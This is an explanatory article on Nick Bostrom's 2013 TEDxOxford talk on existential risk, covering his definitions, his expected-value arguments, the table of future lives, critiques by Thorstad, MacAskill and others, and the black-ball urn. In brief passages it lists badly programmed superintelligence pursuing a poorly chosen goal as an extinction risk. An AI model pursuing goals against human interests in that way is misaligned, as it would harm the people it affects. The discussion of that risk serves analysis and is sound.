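# Nick Bostrom's TEDxOxford talk "The End of Humanity" (2013)

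## The talk, its occasion and its main terms

"The End of Humanity" is a talk on existential risk that the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom gave at TEDxOxford. It was online by March 2013. An existential risk is a risk that Earth-originating intelligent life will go extinct prematurely, or that something will permanently and drastically destroy its potential. Bostrom argues that preventing this matters more than almost anything else people could work on, and that the main dangers lie in technologies nobody has built yet.

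Bostrom made the same case at length in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (the "companion paper"), published in the journal Global Policy in February 2013. The account of the talk below relies on one blog report and the video's description. The detailed reasoning comes from the companion paper.

33rd Square's blog report, *The End of Humanity* (2013), is dated 26 March. According to the post, Bostrom argued that studying existential risk is important and complained that academics had written little about it compared with snowboarding and dung beetles. The post also includes a chart of existential risks but does not identify it as one of his slides. The words it attributes to Bostrom match the abstract of the companion paper exactly, so they are poor evidence of what he said on stage.

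### The event and the speaker

TEDx events are organised independently by local people, under general guidance from the TED conference. University of Oxford students organised TEDxOxford. The video of the talk is titled "The end of humanity: Nick Bostrom at TEDxOxford", and its description is a short biography of Bostrom that does not mention existential risk. It describes him as having thought about human enhancement, nanotechnology and cloning long before they became mainstream concerns. At the time, he was a professor in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and the founding director of two research groups, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology. He had also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which promotes the use of technology to extend human capabilities and lifespans.

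The Future of Humanity Institute was the more important of the two for this subject. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, traces it to a gift of more than £70 million that the IT entrepreneur James Martin made to Oxford in 2005. Only a small part of the money went to Bostrom, enough to employ a few people for three years. Much of the institute's early work was on the ethics of human enhancement, but it also researched the gravest dangers to humanity. In the early 2010s its staff began to spend more time on artificial intelligence. Bostrom was writing a book about catastrophic risks in general, and the chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book, *Superintelligence* (2014). He gave the TEDxOxford talk shortly before the book came out, and it still covers the whole range of existential risks. His 2015 TED talk, *What Happens When Our Computers Get Smarter Than We Are?*, focuses on AI.

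According to its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, after the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts. On his website, Bostrom blames "bureaucratic strangulation" by the faculty administration, but adds that work of this kind now has much broader support and that the institute had essentially served its purpose. Oxford called the decision difficult and the institute's contribution important, in a statement reprinted in the forum post *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down*. Bostrom is now principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit he founded.

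### Earlier versions of the argument

By 2013 Bostrom had been making this argument for more than a decade. The term "existential risk" goes back to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), a paper he first drafted in 2001. He applied it to any risk that, if it came true, would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The paper already contains most of his later themes. He thought that people's instincts about danger come from long experience with wild animals, car accidents, epidemics and wars, which all leave survivors who can learn from them, whereas an existential catastrophe allows no second attempt. He was also surprised, given the stakes, by how little systematic work anyone had done on these risks.

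In July 2005 Bostrom presented the idea to a general audience at the TEDGlobal conference. His talk, *A philosophical quest for our biggest problems*, named existential risk as the second of three big problems, alongside death and the fact that life is usually less wonderful than it could be. According to the transcript on the language-learning site Kekenet (2016), he said that only four recent studies had tried to estimate the probability of existential risk. *Nick Bostrom's TED talk and setting priorities*, a forum post about the talk, objects that problems so different in size hardly belong in one category. Bostrom put ordinary deaths at 56 million a year, whereas a 1 per cent reduction in existential risk could save 10³² lives if future generations are counted. Whether or not Bostrom saw the post, the companion paper gives existential risk the kind of priority the post argued for.

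The following year he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, where his argument came close to its 2013 form. In the talk, transcribed in IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), he divided existential risks by origin. He argued that natural hazards such as meteors and earthquakes will probably not cause human extinction in the next hundred years, because humans have survived them for hundreds of thousands. Human activity, however, keeps producing things that humans have no record of surviving, especially new technologies. He wanted prevention efforts to focus mainly on these human-made risks.

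Bostrom also cited published estimates of the danger, including 30 per cent over 500 years from the philosopher John Leslie, 50 per cent over a century from the astronomer Martin Rees, and his own 25 per cent. He admitted that all of them were, to some extent, "grabbed from a hat". According to a later reading list, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Existential Risk*, Rees's figure was about whether our present civilisation would survive the century. That is a different risk, because a civilisation can fall without humanity dying out, and if people eventually rebuild, no existential catastrophe has taken place.

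### What the terms mean

The mistake about Rees's figure is easy to make because "existential risk" sounds like it means any major disaster, but Bostrom defines it more narrowly in the companion paper. Each part of his definition includes or excludes certain cases.

The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" is deliberately broader than *Homo sapiens*. If people evolved, or used technology to change themselves, until they no longer counted as the same biological species, that need not be a catastrophe, and Bostrom thinks it might be very desirable. He suggests that permanently preventing all such changes could itself be an existential catastrophe. Readers who do not share his hopes for human enhancement may object to this.

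"Premature" excludes an ending that comes after humanity has realised a reasonably large part of its potential. Bostrom counts it as a success if our descendants flourish for billions of years and then die when the universe runs out of usable energy. "Potential" widens the definition to include futures in which humanity survives but loses that potential. The 2013 definition refers to potential for *desirable* development, a word missing from the 2002 version, so it explicitly requires a judgement about which futures are good.

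An existential catastrophe is what happens when an existential risk comes true. In an interview with Global Policy, Bostrom described it as something that has never happened in human history. Whether something counts as an existential risk depends on what people know at the time. His 2002 example is the first atomic bomb test, when there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because the people who had to decide could not rule out that outcome.

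To sort the ways in which humanity could lose its future, the companion paper uses the idea of technological maturity. A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and its control over nature are close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved. Such a civilisation could presumably colonise space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build superintelligent minds. It need not actually do any of this, so long as it could do so quickly if it chose. Four classes of existential risk follow:

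- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there, for instance because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
- Flawed realisation: humanity gets there, but in a way that wastes most of what the future could have been worth and that nobody can put right. One of Bostrom's examples is a rich world of machines that have replaced people and have no conscious experience.
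- Subsequent ruination: humanity gets there with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

The first two are matters of fact. The last two depend on a view about what makes a future good, which Bostrom acknowledges.

Expected value is a way to compare such outcomes with everyday ones. To calculate the expected value of an act, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. An act with a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives, and no effect otherwise, has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 lives. By this measure it is better than an act certain to save five people, even though it has a 99 per cent chance of saving no one. A small probability can therefore matter a great deal when the outcome is large enough, and Bostrom holds that the possible future is very large.

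Whether to count that future at all is a moral question. The companion paper mostly works with an impersonal view, on which possible future lives count as much as present ones. Bostrom explicitly assumes that lives usually have significant positive value and that this value adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place, or on whether the person already exists or will come into existence as a result of others' choices. He presents this as a simplified version of one important class of moral theories and does not try to prove it.

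On a person-affecting view, the moral importance of an act depends on how it affects people who exist or will exist anyway. If a war killed every human being, the deaths of those alive at the time would count on both this view and the impersonal view. The loss of all the lives that would have come afterwards would count only on the impersonal view. It would not count on the person-affecting view because those people would never exist, so the war would not harm them. Extinction is terrible on either view, but on the person-affecting view its badness is on the scale of billions of deaths.

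Bostrom briefly argues that even someone with a person-affecting view should care about how well things go over the very long run, because people in a technologically mature civilisation might have no fixed limit to their lifespans. The argument applies only to people who live to benefit from this, and it gives no reason to count anyone who would otherwise never have been born.

### The grid of scope and severity

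Bostrom uses a diagram to compare existential risks with other misfortunes. One axis shows a risk's scope (how many people it affects), and the other shows its severity (how badly it affects each of them). He leaves out probability, which would need a third axis.

The 2002 version had six boxes. Scope could be personal, local or global, and a risk was either endurable or terminal, with existential risks in the global and terminal box. The companion paper has a finer grid. Severity now runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. The three lower rows hold these examples:

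| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Warming of 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss because one person suffers it and can still have a good life afterwards. A thinning ozone layer is also endurable but affects everyone, so it sits in the same column two rows higher. Two more rows above the global one cover risks that affect humanity over many generations (trans-generational) and over all or almost all future generations (pan-generational). Human extinction goes in the top right-hand corner because its scope is pan-generational and its severity is crushing.

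The upper rows are about time, as two examples from the 2006 talk show. In IEET's transcript, Bostrom calls ageing a terminal risk of global scope because it kills everyone. He did not place it any higher because a later generation might still cure it if people now alive fail to. He put the disappearance of one beetle species in a higher row, even though nobody would notice it, because the species would be gone for good.

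Some very bad events therefore fall outside the top corner. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as endurable on the global scale because humanity could eventually recover. Such an event would still be terminal for many of the people caught up in it, and Bostrom stressed that an endurable risk is not necessarily acceptable or minor.

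Whether extinction belongs in the top row also depends on one's moral view. If only people who exist or will exist anyway can be harmed, extinction harms no later generations, and its scope shrinks to everyone alive when it happens. On the impersonal view, extinction stays in the corner and is more serious than any equally probable risk lower down or further to the left. However, the grid has no scale, so the difference in seriousness between the corner and the box next to it could be small or enormous.

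## Why Bostrom says existential risk outweighs other concerns

The grid of scope and severity ranks existential risks above other misfortunes but leaves open by how much. In the companion paper, Bostrom tries to answer that by estimating how much value an existential catastrophe would destroy. He does not number the steps of his argument, but they come to this:

1. If humanity avoids existential catastrophe, the future could contain an enormous number of good lives, at least 10¹⁶ of them.
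2. Those lives matter as much as the lives of people alive now, and their value adds up.
3. An existential catastrophe would destroy all or nearly all of that value.
4. People alive today can make such a catastrophe at least slightly less likely.
5. The right way to compare actions is by their expected value, even when the probabilities are very small.

Conclusion: anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should treat reducing existential risk as a dominant consideration.

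### What an existential catastrophe would destroy

Bostrom argues that an existential catastrophe would be far worse than the worst events in history. He shows a graph of world population over the last century, on which the two world wars, the Holocaust and the Spanish flu are barely visible as a slight, temporary slowing of growth. Human extinction would appear as a drop to zero, but Bostrom thinks even that would leave out most of the loss, which lies in the future, beyond the period the graph covers.

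Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. In a world of seven billion people, the total war kills only 70 million more than the 99 per cent war, but it also ends a history that might have gone on for another billion years. If that whole possible history were a day, Parfit wrote, civilisation so far would take up a fraction of a second.

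The comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99 per cent war eventually rebuild. If they never did, that war would be an existential catastrophe too (Bostrom's "permanent stagnation"), and the difference in severity between the two wars would be much smaller.

Bostrom gives three estimates of how large the future could be:

| Who lives in it | Main assumptions | Life-years | Lives of 100 years |
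|---|---|---|---|
| Humans on Earth | A billion people at a time, for a billion years | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| Humans across the reachable universe | One planet per 1,000 stars supports a billion people for a billion years | 10³⁴ | 10³² |
| Digital minds | Each star powers 10⁴² computer operations a second for 5 billion years, and a human brain needs 10¹⁷ | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁵² |

(The web version of the paper drops the superscripts, so 10¹⁶ appears there as "1016".)

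The Earth-only estimate requires no new technology. The space-settlement estimate implies about 10¹⁶ inhabited planets. Bostrom admits that several of its inputs are debatable, but says that being wrong by a few orders of magnitude would make little difference. For the digital estimate, he imagines computers running detailed emulations of human brains, and calculates that a single star could power 10²⁵ of them at once. These lives only count if emulated brains have experiences, which he assumes here. He also equates 10⁵⁴ life-years with 10⁷¹ operations, which is too few by a factor of about 30 million, the number of seconds in a year, but this error doesn't affect his argument.

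### From large numbers to maxipok

Bostrom then multiplies these totals by very small reductions in risk. On the Earth-only estimate, cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 100 million lives.

Bostrom assumes only a 1 per cent chance that the estimate of 10⁵² digital lives is right, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. Reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, should therefore be worth 10³⁰ lives. His published paper gives the value as "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10²⁰, which is too low by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, because both numbers are vastly greater than a billion.

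He infers from this that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk may be worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. He adds that saving a billion people would also slightly raise or lower existential risk, and that this side effect would almost certainly matter more than the lives saved.

Numbers this large could also support a quite different priority, which is to develop technology as fast as possible. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, took up this possibility ten years before the talk. He estimated that every second of delay in colonising the local supercluster of galaxies costs about 10²⁹ potential digital lives, or more than 10¹³ if only biological humans count. A utilitarian might conclude that speed matters more than anything. Bostrom's answer was that galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today can realistically change the date of colonisation only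 by years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. For standard utilitarians, he wrote, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". (Later writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction, according to a forum reference entry also called *Astronomical waste*, but Bostrom's title refers to the cost of delay.)

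The companion paper turns this priority into a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The name plays on maximin, an older rule for choosing the action with the best worst case. Bostrom thinks maximin leads to absurd conclusions here because nobody can rule out every existential risk. For example, a physical change in the vacuum of space might already be spreading towards Earth from a distant galaxy. Extinction is therefore the worst case of every action, so following maximin would mean doing whatever is best if everyone is about to die, which Bostrom says is to start partying. Maxipok avoids this problem because it is based on the probability of extinction, which people can affect.

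Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb "at best" and accepts that there are moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. He intends maxipok as a guide to where altruistic effort will do the most good.

### If the risk stays high

The estimate of 10¹⁶ lives assumes that humanity lasts a billion years after escaping one catastrophe. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this assumption in *High risk, low reward*. People who think it is astronomically valuable to reduce existential risk often also think the risk is high, perhaps 20 per cent this century. Thorstad argues that these beliefs are in tension, because if every later century is just as dangerous, humanity probably won't last long whatever anyone does now.

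In his simplest model, which comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same probability of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20 per cent, this is only four centuries' worth of value, and at 0.1 per cent it is nearly a thousand.

If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, so the gain is *fv*, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether it falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one century in expectation.

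Bostrom's result depends greatly on whether the risk persists after this century. On his Earth-only assumptions, a century contains a billion 100-year lives. If the risk stays at 20 per cent per century, surviving this century is worth five billion lives, and reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth 50 lives instead of 100 million.

Thorstad tests several assumptions that could support the larger figure. If the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, cutting this century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth is still worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century. If value does not grow, but the same effort cuts the risk by a tenth in *every* century, the gain is five-ninths of the present century's value.

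What does help is for the danger to be temporary. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. The table shows what it is worth to cut this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like the present one, if the risk is 20 per cent a century while the danger lasts:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
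|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to the situation of a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger will be over after the weekend, it makes sense to do a great deal to survive it. If it will last all year, the person is very unlikely to survive and would do better to enjoy the time left.

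Bostrom had already given some reasons to expect the danger to pass. In the companion paper he argues that once humanity has self-sustaining colonies in space, no disaster on a single planet can kill everyone. A technologically mature civilisation would also have few dangerous technologies left to discover, and it would have superintelligent help in foreseeing threats. Thorstad is sceptical of similar hopes, because future technology will probably be more powerful than today's and could just as well raise the risk. He also does not think that growing wisdom or political unity would be enough. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's population joined a united world, the new government would have 20 times as many people to protect as the country's own government had, and so at most 20 times as much reason to reduce the risk. For China and India, which each have more than 15 per cent, the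 factor would be below seven. He does not assess whether advanced AI could end the dangerous period.

For humanity to expect another billion years, existential risk would have to fall to roughly one in ten million per century. Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives depends on a fall that large, but he says only that the risk after technological maturity might be low, and perhaps extremely low. His reasons make some fall plausible but do not establish one of that size.

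Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also criticises calculations that use cumulative risk, the risk over humanity's whole future, instead of the risk in a particular period. A cut of 10⁻⁸ in cumulative risk would be worth 100 million lives on the Earth-only estimate. But achieving it would require improving humanity's chances of surviving all ten million centuries, which is much harder than making this century slightly safer.

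### Whether possible people count

Other critics accept that the future could be vast but deny that this gives anyone a reason to bring it about. In an abstract posted by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton describes a common objection that we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create more happy people. Clifton also raises a problem for views that simply add up happiness. A very large dystopia might contain more total happiness than a utopia, yet losing the dystopia does not seem terrible.

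In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom calculated that if only people who exist or will exist anyway count, sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. Reducing the risk by 10⁻⁸ would then save 60 of them in expectation. On this view, he thought extinction would be a disaster on a similar scale to world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not completely dominate other concerns.

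The prospect of very long lifespans, which Bostrom also raises in the companion paper, could strengthen the case. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that some people now alive will share in the wealth of a civilisation spread across the stars, their own expected benefit could be astronomical. This holds only if people can keep turning extra resources into extra wellbeing, and Bostrom admitted that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less. The prospect of long lifespans also makes speed important again, because people now alive will die of old age if progress is too slow. Bostrom returned to this trade-off in later work on when to build superintelligence.

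James Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that it does not matter exactly when humanity disappears. He allows that it matters to particular generations, who have their own reasons for wanting successors, but he does not think a longer human history is better from an impersonal point of view. If he is right, the number of possible future lives does not affect how bad extinction would be.

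Bostrom cites Lenman in a note without trying to refute him, and argues that many other moral outlooks also support reducing existential risk. The philosopher Robert Adams, for example, sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Most people also have strong preferences that a catastrophe would frustrate, and they may have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. Many religious believers would expect God to be displeased if humans destroyed His creation. Bostrom also argues that if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, killing everyone is presumably wrong too. More recently, Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, describes theorists who think the existence of humanity has value of its own, apart from the welfare of future people.

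These outlooks give people who reject Bostrom's way of counting lives a reason to care about extinction, but they don't give existential risk the overwhelming priority that comes from multiplying by 10¹⁶. Bostrom says the degree of priority may vary greatly between moral theories.

### Futures between good and ruined

Maxipok divides outcomes into those with an existential catastrophe and those without. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, object that this ignores large differences among the futures that count as OK. In one of their examples, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but would also permanently reduce cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable.

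If a surviving future without the government is worth 100, a 99% chance of survival gives an expected value of 99. With the government, the expected value is 95, so following maxipok means choosing the worse option. MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of any action into the change in risk and the change in the value of the surviving future. Here the lower risk adds 1 and the damage to the surviving future subtracts 5.

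Beckstead (2013) made a similar point in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. He agreed that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important but said that Bostrom's argument gives no special reason to protect it by reducing existential risk, since other actions might also improve the long-term future.

Maxipok works well if nearly all likely futures are either close to the best possible or close to worthless. MacAskill and Assadi quote Bostrom acknowledging that the concept of existential risk is less useful if futures vary continuously in value. He also suggested that they might not vary this way, because many reasonably good civilisations could gradually move towards the best path. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, because an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing the arguments. Different groups might also divide up the galaxy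 and use their shares very differently, so the outcome could fall anywhere between worthless and ideal. MacAskill and Assadi think decisions about AI, world government or the ownership of space could fix such arrangements permanently, perhaps this century.

One reader commented on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, that a rule of thumb cannot be false, only more or less useful than other rules. The same reader suspected that most permanent mistakes would eliminate more than 90 per cent of the future's value, making them existential catastrophes anyway. Another pointed out that rival countries would find it much easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values to make permanent.

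The world-government case shows that maxipok cannot be the only rule for someone who cares about the long-term future. But the objection does not make the stakes any smaller, since losing 5 per cent of the future matters so much only because the future is astronomically valuable.

### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

Suppose a donor can either save a billion people for certain or lower existential risk by one in a hundred billion billion (10⁻²⁰). On the digital-minds estimate, lowering the risk is 10²¹ times better. Philosophers call the willingness to bet on such small chances fanaticism, and many see it as a sign that something is wrong with the underlying theory.

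Bostrom concedes in a note that extremely small chances and infinite values raise important unresolved problems, which he leaves aside. He discusses infinity in a separate paper, *Infinite Ethics*. If the universe already contains infinitely many happy and unhappy people, adding or removing a finite number does not change the totals, so theories that add up value may be unable to recommend anything. According to the summary on his website, he found that every remedy he considered had serious side effects.

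One possible remedy for fanaticism is to set a limit on how good the world can be, so that some chances are too small to justify a given sacrifice. MacAskill and Assadi find that this has strange results. The best thing to do today could depend on how well life went in ancient societies or alien civilisations, because that affects how close the world already is to the limit.

The argument can be defended more modestly without the 10⁻²⁰ example. If a major international effort could cut the risk of extinction this century from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, it would save an expected 70 million of seven billion people, before counting anyone in the future. This version doesn't rely on a minuscule chance. The difficulty is finding something that would achieve such a reduction. Bostrom assumes a reduction in his calculations without showing that any particular project would produce it, and he suggests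 that funding research may be the most cost-effective step. On his website he warns that well-intentioned efforts "might unwittingly be making things worse".

He also says there that people mistake him for a "consequentialist fanatic" who would support any policy that someone claimed would reduce existential risk. He explains that many of his papers work out what follows from particular assumptions, and that his overall views are more tentative. The companion paper partly supports this, since it states its moral assumptions openly and limits maxipok to impersonal concern. But anyone who accepts those assumptions still has to decide whether to take the bet on 10⁻²⁰, and Bostrom does not explain how they could refuse it.

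## Where the danger lies and what a safe path would be

In the companion paper, Bostrom argues that most existential risk is anthropogenic, meaning that it arises from human activity, and that very little comes from nature. He thinks the worst dangers are linked to technologies that do not exist yet.

### Natural hazards and new inventions

The companion paper repeats the argument from Bostrom's 2006 talk that natural hazards are unlikely to wipe out humanity soon, given that it has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. If natural hazards had a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity each century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be about two in a billion. At 0.1 per cent a century, it would be about 14 per cent, so survival would not be especially lucky. Humanity's survival so far therefore makes a high natural risk very hard to believe, but it is compatible with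 a risk of one in a thousand a century.

For a lower figure than that, Bostrom relies on studies of particular hazards. In his 2002 paper, he cited an estimate that an object at least a kilometre wide hits Earth about once every 500,000 years. He thought an object would probably have to be 3 to 10 kilometres wide to kill everyone.

Bostrom admits that the argument from survival loses some force because nobody can look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone. Observers always find that their world has escaped one, however dangerous it has been. Suppose a thousand inhabited planets each faced a 90 per cent chance of destruction. About a hundred would survive, and the inhabitants of every one would see a past without extinction. Bostrom and two colleagues named this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper, which the Future of Humanity Institute listed as showing how the effect can bias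 some risk estimates. Evidence that does not depend on our own survival, such as a count of the asteroids now in orbit, is less affected.

The line between natural and anthropogenic risk is also blurry. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that travel, the food trade and crowded cities may make a global epidemic more likely than ever, so our survival of past plagues is weaker evidence that we would survive the next one. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) describes more recent work in which researchers question the idea of a purely "natural" catastrophe. Researchers now often separate the hazard from how exposed and vulnerable people are to it.

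There is no record for new technologies. The companion paper says that advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology (building things with molecular precision) and machine intelligence could pose significant risks in the coming decades. The 2002 paper explains these risks in more detail. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally created a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Bostrom feared that a similar change could make human smallpox deadlier, and he noted that the research quickly appeared in the open literature. Nanotechnology might allow someone to build bacteria-sized robots that copy themselves and eat organic matter, and he expected a defence to be harder to develop than the weapon. Machine intelligence might pursue a badly chosen goal.

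In the same paper, he ranked the possible causes of sudden extinction by rough probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second, with badly programmed superintelligence fourth and an engineered virus fifth. Natural disease was ninth and an asteroid or comet tenth. He offered the order as a starting point for discussion.

A missing track record removes one good reason for confidence in a technology, but does not show that the technology is dangerous. Bostrom answers, as he did about the first atomic bomb test, that a danger counts as a risk until people can rule it out. Reassuring calculations may also be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious mistake. If the real chance of disaster in that case is 1 per cent, the overall risk is about one in 100,000, ten thousand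 times the original figure. The same reasoning applies to poorly understood natural hazards, so it raises the estimates for both the natural and the technological risks that Bostrom compares.

### Four ways to lose the future

Extinction is one of Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe. The classes differ in when things go wrong relative to technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation can do nearly everything that is feasible.

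| Class | When it goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Before maturity | Someone releases an engineered virus that kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Maturity never comes | A stable world regime blocks further technological change |
| Flawed realisation | As humanity reaches maturity | Rival colonists burn up the resources of space in a race to claim them |
| Subsequent ruination | After maturity | A hostile extraterrestrial civilisation attacks |

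Permanent stagnation is hard to bring about. Bostrom expects that survivors of a nuclear war would eventually rebuild, so a permanent collapse would need an additional cause, such as the loss of a resource that recovery depends on. An endless cycle of collapse and recovery would need a cause that brought down every civilisation but never killed everyone. The longer such a cycle lasted, the more likely it would be to end, either in extinction or with a civilisation that escaped collapse.

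Subsequent ruination matters least for decisions today, because the only thing people can do about it now is to reach maturity in good condition.

If stagnation is a catastrophe, humanity cannot make itself safe by giving up new technology for good. Whether it is one depends on how much value one thinks a mature civilisation would add. A stagnant world could in principle contain all 10¹⁶ lives in Bostrom's Earth-only estimate. Stagnation would lose nearly all of the future's potential value only if the much larger estimates for space settlement and digital minds also count, or if life in a mature civilisation would be far better than life now.

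### The rocket

Bostrom compares the present human condition to a rocket in midair. A rocket can stand on the launch pad for a long time and drift in space for even longer, but in midair it burns fuel that will soon run out. If it uses just enough fuel to hover, it will stay up longer and then crash. It does better to burn fuel faster for a while and escape Earth's gravity. Similarly, Bostrom thinks humanity should look for a sustainable trajectory rather than try to prolong its current state.

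Bostrom says that besides technology, humanity needs insight into what is worth doing and the ability to coordinate globally, and that it may matter which comes first. Some technologies might be fatal to any civilisation that acquires them before it has enough insight and coordination, so he does not conclude that technology should advance as fast as possible.

Bostrom partly acknowledges a limit of the rocket analogy. Engineers can work out how much fuel a rocket needs, but he says the problem of minimising existential risk has no known solution. Engineers also know that a rocket is stable once it reaches space, whereas the similar safety of technological maturity is a hope. Thorstad's doubts about whether the dangerous period will end apply here too.

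### The urn and the black ball

The companion paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn to explain why the order of discoveries could matter. A "black ball" is a technology that is easy to make, does extremely widespread harm, and has no effective defense. If many people could get hold of it, some of them would use it. Nuclear weapons might have been like this, but they need fissile material that is rare and expensive to produce.

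The image later became central to Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which he discussed at TED2019 with Chris Anderson, the head of TED. According to the transcript on the subtitling site Amara, Bostrom defined a black ball there as a technology that invariably destroys the civilisation that discovers it, unless that civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means roughly the world as it is, with no reliable way to stop either dangerous individuals or the worst failures of cooperation between states. He also set a lower threshold for destruction than in 2013. A billion deaths would be enough, even without an existential catastrophe.

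Bostrom asked the audience to imagine that baking sand in a microwave could set off a nuclear explosion. Physics rules this out, but nobody could have known that before doing the physics. Anderson objected that if nuclear explosions were so easy, they would have happened naturally and life would never have evolved. Bostrom replied that some things are easy to do on purpose but do not happen by chance, such as stacking ten blocks.

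A technology can also be a black ball because of the incentives it creates. During the Cold War, governments spent more than $10 trillion on 70,000 nuclear warheads, although few people thought the result desirable. If either side had been able to strike first without fear of retaliation, both might have felt compelled to attack. Ordinary people can face bad incentives too. Emitting greenhouse gases makes each person's life a little more convenient, and one person's emissions do almost no harm. But if the same total emissions were enough to cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming by 2100, the combined result would be a disaster.

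Bostrom considered four possible responses. He thought a general halt to technology was neither feasible nor desirable, though he favoured slowing work in a few areas, such as bioweapons. He also supported tighter control where there is a good opportunity. For example, laboratories could order DNA from four or five places in the world instead of each owning a machine to make it.

Reducing the number of people who want to cause destruction would help only a little, because it takes only one of them to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom guessed that halving their number might cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent. If 100 people each had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 99.4 per cent. With 50 people, it would still be 92.3 per cent.

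His other two responses were constant surveillance, so that police could stop anyone who started to do something catastrophic, and global governance strong enough to prevent great-power wars and arms races. He thought the world would probably need both to protect itself against every kind of black ball.

### When the remedy is the catastrophe

Bostrom concedes that surveillance and global control could themselves cause an existential catastrophe. A government able to watch everyone and suppress dangerous information might become a repressive regime that nobody could ever overthrow. In the companion paper he classes this as a risk of permanent stagnation or flawed realisation, and says that surveillance and drugs that alter the brain could keep such a regime in power permanently. In 2019 he again stressed that surveillance and global control carry "massive risks".

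He also worries about weaker versions of the same problem. Governments could exploit speculative fears to justify aggression, costly security agencies or restrictions on civil liberties, and this could increase existential risk overall.

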